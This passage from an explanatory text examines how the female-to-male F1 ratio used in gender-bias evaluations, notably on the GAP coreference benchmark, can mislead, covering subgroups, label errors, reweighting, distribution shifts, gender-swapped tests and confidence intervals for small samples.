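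Few studies would reveal such a conflict. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on gender bias, most of them about methods for reducing it, and only two used more than three metrics of how gender affects a model's results on a task. They recommend using many metrics or explaining which harm the chosen metric captures.

A ratio can also move closer to 1 while the largest difference between groups grows. Narla adjusted a model that predicts defaults on farm loans so that it would flag different types of business at similar rates. The ratio for partnerships against corporations moved from 0.653 to 1.042, but the largest gap between any two business types more than tripled, from 0.009 to 0.031, because the model now flagged 16–19% of each type instead of about 2%. On consumer loans, the ratio for the poorest quarter of borrowers against the richest fell from 2.778 to 0.973, but the model went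 from flagging under 4% of borrowers to flagging about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Narla notes that part of the increase may come from a change in how the method sets its thresholds rather than from the fairness adjustment.

### Subgroups within each gender

A ratio near 1 can hide differences among women or among men. Suppose a hiring program finds 90 of 100 qualified women under 50 but only 50 of 100 qualified older women, while it finds 70 of 100 qualified men in each age group. Recall is 140/200 = 0.70 for both genders. If each gender also has 30 false positives, both F1 scores are 280/370 = 0.757 and the ratio is 1, even though the program misses half of the qualified older women.

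A British test of police face recognition shows how large such differences can be. The National Physical Laboratory examined the tool that UK police use to search a national database for suspects. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, at one setting the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%), a gap that a comparison by race alone or gender alone would miss.

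The forces also disagreed with the tool's critics about which errors matter. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the forces complained of getting fewer potential suspects from a more accurate version. Someone the tool wrongly matched would presumably give false positives more weight.

### People who are neither women nor men

A female-to-male ratio can't show how a program treats people who are neither women nor men. GAP contains only masculine and feminine pronouns, and Kappl's test set includes only women and men.

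A ratio that compares only "he" and "she" can be near 1 even when a model rarely uses other pronouns. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 language models, released up to May 2025, on "he", "she", singular "they" and eight newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". In one test, the models completed sentences about people in various occupations without being told the person's gender. Some, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral, used "he" and "she" in fairly equal proportions, so their ratio would be near 1. But most models used "they" in fewer than 10% of their answers, and none used the newer pronouns.

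Another test checked whether a model keeps using the pronoun it has been given. Shan and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the model's accuracies on the 11 pronouns by their mean to get CV, then score the model as 1/(1 + CV). If a model is 90% accurate on "he" and "she" but 30% accurate on the other nine, its F/M accuracy ratio is 1 and its score is about 0.64. However, like the ratio, the score is a perfect 1 for a model that is only 10% accurate on every pronoun.

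### Harms that don't count as errors

Labels that are wrong more often for one group can make unequal results look equal. For example, doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from troponin, a protein in the blood, but Straw and colleagues note that the standard troponin criteria miss one in five heart attacks in women.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have heart attacks, but the records list all of the men's and only 80 of the women's. A classifier finds 90 of the men's heart attacks, with 10 false positives, and 72 of the women's recorded ones, with 8 false positives. Measured against the records, F1 is 0.90 for both groups and the ratio is 1. If the classifier also misses the 20 unrecorded heart attacks, the women's true F1 is 144/(144 + 8 + 28) = 0.80, and the true ratio is 0.89. If it had caught some of them, those correct answers would have counted as false positives and lowered the women's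 measured F1.

Checking for this requires evidence from outside the labels. Narla describes hiring research by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled the data so that both groups had equal base rates. The usual metrics then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. In an audit study, researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

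Even with perfect labels, a ratio near 1 can hide other harms that the test doesn't measure. Kappl found that translation systems rendered the German word for a female teacher as "maestra" in Spanish and the word for a male teacher as "profesor". Both translations count as correct because they have the right gender, but "maestra" usually suggests a primary school and "profesor" a secondary school or university.

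## Does a ratio below 1 show that the classifier is biased?

A ratio below 1 can come from the test data instead of the classifier. On GAP, guessing names at random gives an F/M F1 ratio below 1 because the feminine passages contain more names than the masculine ones. Kocijan and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.884 for random guessing on the test set, about as low as the worst of the 16 trained programs they examined.

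Some researchers would call the gap bias in either case. For example, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for any difference in performance between groups. But calling the gap bias doesn't identify its cause, which developers need to know to decide whether to fix the program, the test or neither.

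### Why random guessing scores below 1 on GAP

Kocijan and colleagues marked every personal name in GAP's 2,000 test passages by hand. The feminine passages turned out to be harder in two ways:

| | Feminine passages | Masculine passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of names | 6.30 | 5.55 |
| Average position of the correct name (1 = closest to the pronoun) | 2.32 | 1.86 |

A program that guesses at random is less likely to pick the correct name when a passage contains more names. On average, it would get fewer right on 60 feminine passages with six names each than on 60 masculine passages with five names each. GAP marks only two names per passage, one correct and one incorrect, so the program may also pick an unmarked name.

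| | Feminine | Masculine | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 10 | 12 | |
| Marked incorrect name | 10 | 12 | |
| Unmarked name | 40 | 36 | |
| Accuracy | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.88 |

The F1 ratio is closer to 1 than the accuracy ratio because, as explained earlier, choosing a marked incorrect name counts against F1 twice, while choosing an unmarked name, which is just as wrong, counts only once. In GAP's sentence "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison", the marked names are Kathleen, the correct answer, and Theresa, so guessing "Myra" lowers F1 less than guessing "Theresa". Feminine passages have more unmarked names, so more of the wrong guesses on them count only once.

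Kocijan and colleagues use the accuracy ratio instead of the F1 ratio partly for this reason, and partly because their weighting method requires a score that is a simple average over passages, which F1 is not.

### Reweighting the passages

The method gives each passage a weight, so that some count for more than others. It works as follows:

1. List the properties that could make a passage harder but have nothing to do with bias. Here they are the number of names and the position of the correct name.
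2. For each value of each property, require equal total weight in both groups. For example, the feminine passages with six names must together weigh as much as the masculine passages with six names.
3. Require that no weight is negative, that the weights add up to the number of passages, and that each gender gets half of the total.
4. Among all the weights that meet these conditions, choose those that are as even as possible. To do this, take the larger weight in every pair of same-gender passages, add these up, and make the sum as small as possible.

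Step 4 limits the damage the weighting can do. If a few passages had huge weights, a program's score would depend on whether it happened to get them right. Kocijan and colleagues prove that minimizing this sum also minimizes an upper bound on such accidental changes in the score. Replacing the larger weight in each pair with an extra variable makes all the conditions linear, so standard linear-programming software can find the solution.

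For example, a classifier might get 80% of passages with few names right and 50% of passages with many names right, regardless of gender.

| | Passages | Correct | Weight per passage | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, few names | 40 | 32 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Feminine, many names | 60 | 30 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Masculine, few names | 60 | 48 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Masculine, many names | 40 | 20 | 1.25 | 50 |

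Without weights, accuracy is 62% on feminine passages and 68% on masculine ones, a ratio of 0.91. With weights, it is 65% on both, a ratio of 1. If the program had instead scored 75% and 40% on the two kinds of feminine passage, weighting would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.88, removing the part of the gap due to the number of names and leaving the rest.

On GAP itself, Kocijan and colleagues tested the weights on simple rules that ignore gender:

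| Rule for choosing a name | F1 ratio | Accuracy ratio | Weighted accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.884 | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| Closest to the pronoun | 0.850 | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Second closest | 0.923 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Third closest | 1.270 | 1.347 | 1.006 |

Before weighting, the rule that picks the third-closest name appears to favor women because the correct name is third-closest more often in feminine passages. The last column is mainly a check on the arithmetic, since the method always gives a ratio of 1 for any rule that depends only on the two properties. When software rather than people identified the names, the weighted ratios were usually near 1, but the third-closest rule still had ratios of 1.12 and 1.15.

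### What happened to the trained programs

Kocijan and colleagues then rescored 16 trained programs. These five are representative:

| Program | Accuracy ratio | Weighted accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, without training on GAP | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| BERT, trained on GAP | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Kenton Lee's 2018 program | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| RefReader | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Twelve of the 16 ratios moved by 0.01 or less, and none moved by more than 0.03. Eight fell, six stayed the same and two rose. If the extra names had caused the gaps, the ratios below 1 should have risen toward 1. The confound was real, but it did not explain these programs' gaps.

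A likely reason is that good programs use the meaning of a sentence, so extra names distract them less than they would distract a random guesser. Kocijan and colleagues suggest this because they found that the better programs changed least. They did not rescore the four programs that Webster and colleagues used to introduce the ratio in 2018. Those programs were weaker, so the extra names may account for more of their gaps.

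The weights also have a weakness. Some kinds of passage are so rare among the masculine examples that the few available ones get very large weights, up to 9.72 compared with an average of 1. Kocijan and colleagues therefore made a second version that excludes passages with more than 15 names or with a correct name in fifth place or later. This left 1,670 passages, and most programs' ratios again changed little. They recommend this version but warn that GAP may contain other, unidentified imbalances. The difference in subject matter mentioned earlier may be one.

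Not everyone who describes GAP accounts for this problem. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the reanalysis in its entry on the corpus. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, write that GAP allows masculine and feminine cases to be compared "without confounding bias". They know that feminine passages tended to have more names, but believe that Webster and colleagues corrected this by filtering the corpus. Kocijan and colleagues counted the names in the filtered test set and still found the difference.

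### Why the best possible classifier can score unequally

GAP's extra names are one case of a general problem. Pfohl and colleagues consider the best possible predictor, learned from unlimited data by a perfect method. For any combination of inputs, it gives the exact share of such people who are positive. Even this predictor usually performs unequally across groups whose data differ. The paper distinguishes several ways the data can differ, and three of them cover most of the argument.

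**Covariate shift** means that the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but the probability of each label for a given input is the same in every group. Suppose a company grades applicants on a skills test, and for women and men alike, 90% of those with an A are qualified, 60% with a B, 40% with a C and 10% with a D. A larger share of women than of men get a B or C.

| Grade | Women | Qualified women | Men | Qualified men |
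|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 80 | 72 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 50 | 5 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

A program given only the grade makes the fewest mistakes by passing everyone with an A or a B. It then passes 100 women, 75 of them qualified, and 100 men, 84 of them qualified. F1 is 0.75 for women and 0.84 for men, a ratio of 0.89. Half of each group is qualified, so prevalence can't explain the gap. F1 is lower for women because more of them have borderline grades, which are harder to classify.

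**Label shift** means that prevalence differs between the groups, but positives look alike in both, and so do negatives, as when a disease is rarer in women but causes the same symptoms in both sexes. The earlier example with 100 qualified women and 500 qualified men fits this description. The error rates were equal, but lower precision for women lowered the ratio to 0.70.

**Outcome shift** means that the groups have the same mix of inputs, but the same input goes with a different rate of outcomes in each group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have high blood pressure, and another 100 of each have normal blood pressure. Fewer of the women smoke, but the records don't include smoking. Of those with high blood pressure, 50 women and 70 men fall ill. Of those with normal blood pressure, 10 women and 30 men do. A program that uses only blood pressure makes the fewest mistakes by flagging everyone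 with high blood pressure.

The three examples give these results:

| | Women's recall | Men's recall | Women's precision | Men's precision | F/M F1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Label shift | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Outcome shift | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Covariate shift and outcome shift both give a ratio of 0.89 here, although women have lower recall than men in one case and higher recall in the other. A reader can't tell from the ratio alone which shift produced it.

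Giving the program people's gender doesn't solve the problem. In the label-shift example, only 47% of the women the program passes are qualified. If the program were given everyone's gender and no other new information, it could reduce its errors among women from 110 to 100 by rejecting all of them. Its accuracy would go up, but its recall for women would drop from 0.80 to 0. So the most accurate predictor may not be one that anybody would call fair. Pfohl and colleagues say that their analysis applies only where accurate prediction for every group is consistent with the fairness goal, and that this should not be taken for granted.

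"Best possible" also means best with the given inputs. If the skills test puts many women in the middle grades because it measures their skills poorly, the company could use a better test.

### Finding out which difference is responsible

Pfohl and colleagues test whether a difference in a particular characteristic explains a gap between groups' scores. They weight the whole test population to match one group on that characteristic, then compare the classifier's score on the weighted population with its actual score on the group. In the skills-test example, weighting all 400 applicants to match the women's mix of grades would produce the same score as the women's, so the grades account for the gap.

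Adjusting for the inputs removes the gap under covariate shift, and adjusting for the true labels removes it under label shift if the program doesn't use gender. Neither adjustment is enough under outcome shift. The blood-pressure program assigns a 60% risk to everyone with high blood pressure, but the true risk is 50% for women and 70% for men. Reweighting by blood pressure can't correct these errors.

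Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each situation. The results generally agreed with the theory, which supports the reasoning. They can't show how common each situation is, because the researchers built the data to fit the definitions.

They also used census survey records from California, for which nobody knows the true causes. One program predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether a person with a low income had public health insurance. They compared racial and ethnic groups, not women and men. Differences in inputs such as occupation and education explained much of the performance gaps for income. They generally didn't for insurance, where adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. So an explanation that works for one task can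 fail for another, even when the data come from the same survey.

The adjustment can also hide a bad program, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the company's program might wrongly reject every applicant with a B because it learned from too few of them.

| | Women | Men | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 if the program passes A and B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| F1 if it passes only A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

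The faulty program is much worse for women because more of them have a B. But it treats women and men with a B the same, so after adjustment for grades its ratio is 1, the same as the good program's. An adjusted ratio of 1 shows that the difference in grades accounts for the gap, but the gap may still have been avoidable.

### When the data leave people out

We have assumed so far that the test data represent the people the program will serve. Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to end up in the data.

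Suppose 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men have a disease. A classifier finds 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups, so F1 is 320/440 = 0.727 for each. Now suppose the test data omit 100 of the ill women because they never went to a hospital. At the same error rates, the women's counts become 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 80 false positives. Their F1 falls to 160/260 = 0.615, and the ratio is 0.85 instead of 1.

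A classifier trained on these records would estimate women's average risk at 11%, because only 100 of the 900 recorded women are ill. The true figure is 20%, but testing the classifier on records from the same hospital would seem to confirm the 11%.

The harm from selection depends on how people are selected. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on people's inputs or their group, the best predictor that uses both remains correct for the whole population, although its average scores may change. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, as in the hospital example, the predictor can be wrong in different ways for different groups. Evaluators can't detect this from the selected data alone, so they need to know how people got into the data.

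Medical researchers have argued over such problems. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray programs wrongly declared patients healthy more often in under-served groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) responded with *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. As the title indicates, they think bias in the datasets makes it hard to attribute the gaps to the programs.

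### Swapping the genders

Reweighting can balance only the properties that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to test a program twice on the same text, changing only the gender. This wouldn't work well on GAP, because swapping genders in Wikipedia articles produces false statements about real people. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses text from 1,575 books, mainly fiction.

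Xie and colleagues looked for passages containing two women's names, two men's names and an ambiguous pronoun, and made three new versions of each. For the sentence "Anna told Beth that Carl had met Dan before she left," one new version swaps Anna with Beth and Carl with Dan. The other two exchange the women and the men, as in "Carl told Dan that Anna had met Beth before he left." Three people labeled every version, and the researchers kept a passage only if all four versions got matching labels, which left 1,002 passages.

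The results for SpanBERT-large show how much the choice of text matters:

| Test set | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 79.80% | 85.10% | 0.94 |
| Fiction, original versions only | 78.44% | 75.25% | 1.04 |
| Counter-GAP, all four versions | 75.40% | 77.25% | 0.98 |

On the original fiction passages, the program seems to do better on women. Once every passage appears in both genders, it does slightly better on men. The original feminine passages must have been easier, which hid the program's slightly better performance on men. Unequal test data can therefore raise or lower the ratio.

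The program may really handle women worse in encyclopedia articles than in novels, so its higher ratio on the novels (0.98, compared with 0.94 on GAP) does not show that the data cause most of the gap between women and men on GAP. Reweighting GAP for names and distance left the program's ratio at 0.93.

Three other programs, all based on BERT or SpanBERT, also did better on masculine versions, with ratios from 0.94 to 0.99. The difference for BERT-large was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. But gains and losses on individual answers can cancel in the overall score, so Xie and colleagues also counted how often a swap changed whether an answer was right. For BERT-large, exchanging women and men changed this in 12.6% of comparisons. Exchanging names within the same gender changed it in 10.3%, so most of the instability came from changing names, regardless of gender. The 2.3-point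 difference was statistically significant, and Xie and colleagues attribute it to gender.

Swapping has limits too. About half of the passages come from old novels, the method works only for two genders, and it relies on features of English. Xie and colleagues caution that finding little or no bias on their test doesn't guarantee that a program is unbiased. The swaps show whether a program responds differently when only the gendered words change, but not how well it handles the text that people actually write about women, which GAP was meant to measure.

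### When adjustment removes part of the harm

That last point leads to a serious objection to all these corrections. Webster and colleagues note that Wikipedia describes women differently from men. For example, women's biographies are more likely to mention marriage or divorce. If real articles about women contain more names, a program that makes more errors when there are many names will get more facts about women wrong. These errors misinform readers even if difficult sentences caused them. Reweighting the test would keep the score from showing this problem but would not fix the program.

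Kocijan and colleagues partly agree. They try to leave unidentified differences in place because these may be signs of bias, and they give rare words as an example. If developers build a program's vocabulary mostly from text about men, passages about women may contain more words the program doesn't know. Balancing the test so that both groups' passages contain equally many unknown words would then hide a consequence of the developers' choices.

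So which differences should an evaluator adjust for? Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, offer two useful cases from face recognition:

- A US government test found that programs failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups. That difference may come from how the testers collected the pictures, and if so, it says nothing about how the programs will perform elsewhere.
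- A program might do worse on women because it does badly with hairstyles that are more common among women. Barocas and colleagues consider it reasonable to attribute this gap to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle is not an accident of the test. Knowing about the hairstyles helps developers find the cause, but doesn't excuse the result.

It makes sense to adjust the ratio for differences that exist only in the test, but to be reluctant to adjust for those that users will also encounter. The extra names in GAP are hard to assign to either kind, because they may partly reflect how Wikipedia's editors write about women and partly how Webster and colleagues selected passages. Reporting both the raw and the adjusted ratio avoids having to decide.

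Testing only under uniform conditions has a similar drawback. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs will miss the disparity. They recommend testing under a range of conditions and reporting each group's results for each condition.

### From unequal scores to worse treatment

Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which are meant to provide conclusive evidence. They consider most well-known comparisons between groups exploratory. An F/M F1 ratio by itself is also exploratory.

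To go further, an evaluator first has to rule out chance and check that the test data represent the people the program will serve. The next step depends on which of two claims the evaluator means by "treats women worse."

Calling a classifier biased can mean that it responds to gender itself, so that a woman gets a worse result than a man would in the same situation. The most direct evidence for this comes from changing only the gender in an example and checking whether the result changes. Comparing similar women and men gives weaker evidence, because they may differ in ways that nobody measured.

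The other claim is that the program works less well for women than it could. This can be true even if the program doesn't use gender at all, as with the one that rejected everyone with a B. The evidence for this claim is a better alternative, and Xie and colleagues found one for BERT-base by adding copies of the training texts with the genders and names swapped. The accuracy gap on Counter-GAP fell from 3.6 points to 0.2, and overall accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. The test was the same before and after, so most of the original gap was due to the program and its training. On OntoNotes, the general coreference corpus, F1 fell slightly, from 74.4 to 73.6.

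Either way, the evaluator must also show that the errors hurt women. In the blood-pressure example, the ratio is below 1 because women get more false alarms than men, but the program also finds a larger share of ill women than of ill men. Whether that is worse treatment depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

The original hiring program, whose ratio is 0.896, is a clearer case because its extra errors on women are all qualified applicants it rejects (20 women, compared with 8 men). The company could change the names and pronouns on the 20 women's applications and run them again. If the program passes many of them, and changing the men's applications in the same way makes it pass fewer of those, it is responding to gender.

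If nothing changes, the company could still try other training data or ask applicants for a work sample. Suppose a new version finds 70 of the 80 qualified women, still with 20 false positives, and its results for men stay the same. The women's F1 rises to 140/170 = 0.824 and the ratio to 0.98, so most of the original gap was avoidable.

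## How many examples does the ratio need?

The hiring program's F/M F1 ratio of 0.896 came from one batch of 200 women and 200 men. Another 400 applicants would almost certainly give a different ratio, even if the program and the applicant pool stayed the same. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such chance differences could be. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

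For the hiring program, the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.01. So 400 applicants are too few to tell whether the program's F1 is the same for women and men or a fifth lower for women.

### An approximate interval

A ratio is usually less certain than either of its two scores, because chance errors in both scores affect it. In the hiring example, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 5.1% of the women's F1 and 3.6% of the men's. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of the ratio is √(5.1² + 3.6²) = 6.3% of its value.

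The calculation is easiest with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

Var(ln R) ≈ Var(F1 female)/(F1 female)² + Var(F1 male)/(F1 male)²

Here R is the F/M ratio, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard error. The approximation, called the delta method, replaces a curve with a straight line near the estimate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method works in large samples for any smooth function of the shares in a confusion matrix, such as the ratio of two selection rates.

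To get the variance of each F1, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, start from a simpler score:

J = TP/(TP + FP + FN)

J is the share of true positives among all cases that are either actually positive or predicted positive. It is an ordinary proportion, so its variance is J(1−J)/ν, where ν = TP + FP + FN. Since F1 = 2J/(1+J), the variance of F1 is approximately

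4J(1−J) / (ν(1+J)⁴) = F1(1−F1)(2−F1)² / (2ν)

A single model of the 2019 winner's design scored 94.0 on masculine and 91.1 on feminine passages in the GAP test set. About 890 of the 1,000 passages for each gender have a correct name. If the model made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, the counts would be roughly these:

| | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 811 | 837 |
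| False positives | 79 | 53 |
| False negatives | 79 | 53 |
| J | 0.837 | 0.888 |
| F1 | 0.911 | 0.940 |
| Standard error of F1 | 0.0070 | 0.0058 |
| Standard error divided by F1 | 0.00772 | 0.00614 |

The interval takes four more steps:

1. The logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.911/0.940) = −0.0316.
2. Its standard error is √(0.00772² + 0.00614²) = 0.0099.
3. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.0316 ± 1.96 × 0.0099, or −0.051 to −0.012.
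4. Converting back with the exponential function gives 0.95 to 0.99.

The gap between the ratio of 0.97 and 1 is therefore probably not due to chance, at least if the errors are independent. With a tenth of the data, the standard error would be √10 times as large, and the interval would run from 0.91 to 1.03.

### The smaller group sets the limit

If one group is much smaller than the other, nearly all of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the smaller group. In the next table, the hiring program's rates stay the same and only the number of applicants changes.

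| Women tested | Men tested | Standard error of the ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 6.3% | 0.79 to 1.01 |
| 20 | 200 | 16.5% | 0.65 to 1.24 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 16.2% | 0.65 to 1.23 |
| 40 | 200 | 12.0% | 0.71 to 1.13 |

With only 20 women, testing another 1,800 men hardly helps, while testing another 20 women narrows the interval a lot. (With groups this small the intervals are only rough.)

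Whether a sample is small depends on the number of positives and errors in it, not the number of people. The formula does not include true negatives, so adding a thousand unqualified women, all correctly rejected, would not change the width of the interval.

The same formula can be used to calculate how large a test set should be. If false positives equal false negatives and each group has n actual positives, the variance of ln F1 is (1−F1)(2−F1)/(2F1 × n). Based on this variance, the next table lists how many actual positives each group needs for an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude 1.

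| True F/M ratio | Men's F1 = 0.60 | Men's F1 = 0.80 | Men's F1 = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 770 | 280 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 1,030 | 300 |
| 0.99 | 74,000 | 24,000 | 5,700 |

A gap of 10% is fairly easy to detect, but most test sets are too small to detect a gap of 1%. The prize-winning entries in the 2019 competition all had ratios of 0.99, measured on 760 passages. With F1 scores as high as theirs, the interval around that ratio is roughly 0.97 to 1.01, so the competition could not show whether any of the winners still performed better on masculine pronouns.

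In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) calculates that a test set needs at least 11,903 sentences to establish, with 95% confidence, that a program is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on the rest. That is 3.8 times as many sentences as WinoBias contains.

Ethayarajh's number is too pessimistic because it comes from a bound that holds for any distribution and assumes the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the program got every sentence wrong. For a program that is right about half the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,540 sentences, or 3,140 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, just enough to detect a gap of that size but far too few to detect a gap of 1 or 2 points.

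### Paired errors and clustered examples

The interval for GAP assumed independent errors, but a program that picks the wrong marked name makes two errors at once, a false positive and a false negative.

If all of the model's errors came in such pairs, it made 79 mistakes on feminine passages, not 158, and F1 is the share of the 890 passages it got right. The variance of F1 is then F1(1−F1)/890, nearly twice the earlier figure. The interval for the ratio widens from 0.95–0.99 to 0.94–0.995, and with a tenth of the data it runs from 0.89 to 1.05. The correct width is probably between the earlier estimate and this one, because a program that picks neither marked name gets only the false negative.

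Clustered examples have a similar effect. The 1,095 feminine pronoun-name pairs in OntoNotes, for example, come from only 104 clusters. With m examples per cluster and a correlation of ρ between results within a cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m−1)ρ. For ten examples per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and the interval 1.9 times as wide. If the correlation were 1, the 1,095 pairs would provide no more information than 104 independent ones.

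### The bootstrap and the randomization test

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula. For GAP, each repetition draws 1,000 feminine passages at random with replacement from the 1,000 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the masculine passages and computes the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Drawing whole passages, or whole clusters in a corpus like OntoNotes, keeps related errors together, which solves the problem above.

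Neither method is reliable when a group has very few positives or errors. Suppose a company tests a program on a small group that includes 8 qualified women, and the program finds all 8 with no false positives. Every bootstrap sample has an F1 of 1 (or, rarely, contains no qualified women and has an undefined F1), so the interval has zero width. The variance formula also gives a variance of zero.

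Lam and colleagues saw such failures when they simulated a million test sets for each of 18 combinations of test size and classifier performance. In small tests, intervals based on the estimated variance contained the true F1 too rarely, and some had zero width or extended above 1. For tests with 100 cases or fewer, Lam and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which calculate the variance from each candidate value of the true score. Their intervals are for a single F1 score, not a ratio.

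Ferrara and colleagues handle small groups with Bayesian statistics, which combines the observed counts with a prior assumption about the rates. They add 1 to each count, draw many sets of rates consistent with the adjusted counts, and compute the fairness measure for each set. For the 8 women, this method gives an F1 between 0.71 and 0.99. The added counts strongly affect the result in a group this small, but the range is more believable than an interval with no width.

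A randomization test checks only whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. To test whether a single program's ratio differs from 1, one can shuffle the gender labels among the examples many times and recompute the ratio each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a ratio at least as far from 1 as the real one, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. For the hiring program, a normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.08.

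Kocijan and colleagues used a randomization test to compare pairs of programs on the same passages. Such a test swaps the two programs' answers on about half the passages, chosen at random, recomputes the difference between their ratios, and repeats. The ratios below are accuracy ratios on the reweighted version of GAP that leaves out unusual passages.

| Programs compared | Ratios | p-value |
|---|---|---|
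| BERT, before and after training on GAP | 0.87 and 0.97 | 0.024 |
| BERT with extra Wikipedia training, before and after training on GAP | 0.92 and 1.01 | 0.017 |
| Kenton Lee's 2018 program, without and with adversarial training | 0.91 and 0.90 | 0.364 |

Training on GAP seems to have made a real difference, but the small drop in the last row could easily be chance. With 1,670 passages, even a change of 0.10 in the first row had a p-value no lower than 0.024, so ranking programs by differences of 0.01 or 0.02 makes little sense.

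A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two groups' scores are equal. The hiring program's interval includes 1, but it also includes 0.80.

### Groups too small to test

Many audits just compare a single number with a fixed cut-off. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that this causes false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones.

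Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate the limits for selection rates. If a program rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections before their test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can detect a disadvantage only in a group of at least 35, and in a group of 35 every member must be rejected. They call the region below these limits the "no-power" zone.

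They also tried their tests on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending risk, with 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small group, a cut-off of 0.1 for the gap in selection rates indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test found no significant gap in any. The consistency is an advantage, but the test would also miss a real disadvantage in a group that small.

*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) also points out that adding one person to a small group can abruptly change the distribution of its scores, because the scores can take only a few values. In one example, a classifier predicts a high income for about 23% of multiracial people in US survey data. In a random sample of 5 such people, the predicted share falls below 20% only if the classifier predicts a high income for none of them, which has a 27% chance of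 happening. In a sample of 6, one person is also less than 20%, so the chance rises to 58%. An auditor who flags groups below 20% would therefore flag this group about twice as often after adding one person, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Briscoe and colleagues also counted how often scores are undefined. A group of n people has (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)/6 possible confusion matrices, and the number of undefined cases depends on how one writes F1:

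| | Undefined when | Group of 10 (286 matrices) | Group of 100 (176,851 matrices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 as 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | everyone is a true negative | 1 | 1 |
| F1 from the reciprocals of precision and recall | there are no true positives | 66 | 5,151 |
| Recall | there are no actual positives | 11 | 101 |

The first formula avoids nearly all the undefined cases by giving a score of 0 when there are no true positives. That doesn't help the ratio much, since a men's score of 0 leaves it undefined anyway. For 10 women and 10 men, the ratio is undefined in 19,096 of the 81,796 possible pairs of matrices, or 23%, even with the first formula. (This counts possible matrices. How often they occur depends on the classifier.)

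Briscoe and colleagues propose the MATCH test (Metric Alignment Trial for Checking Homogeneity) for judging a small group's score. It compares the score with what a group of that size would get if its true rates were the same as a larger reference group's. Suppose the reference group's accuracy is 0.75 and a group of 100 scores 0.80. Groups of 100 with a true accuracy of 0.75 average 75 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.33. Getting 80 correct is better than about 90% of the expected results, which isn't unusual enough to suggest a real difference.

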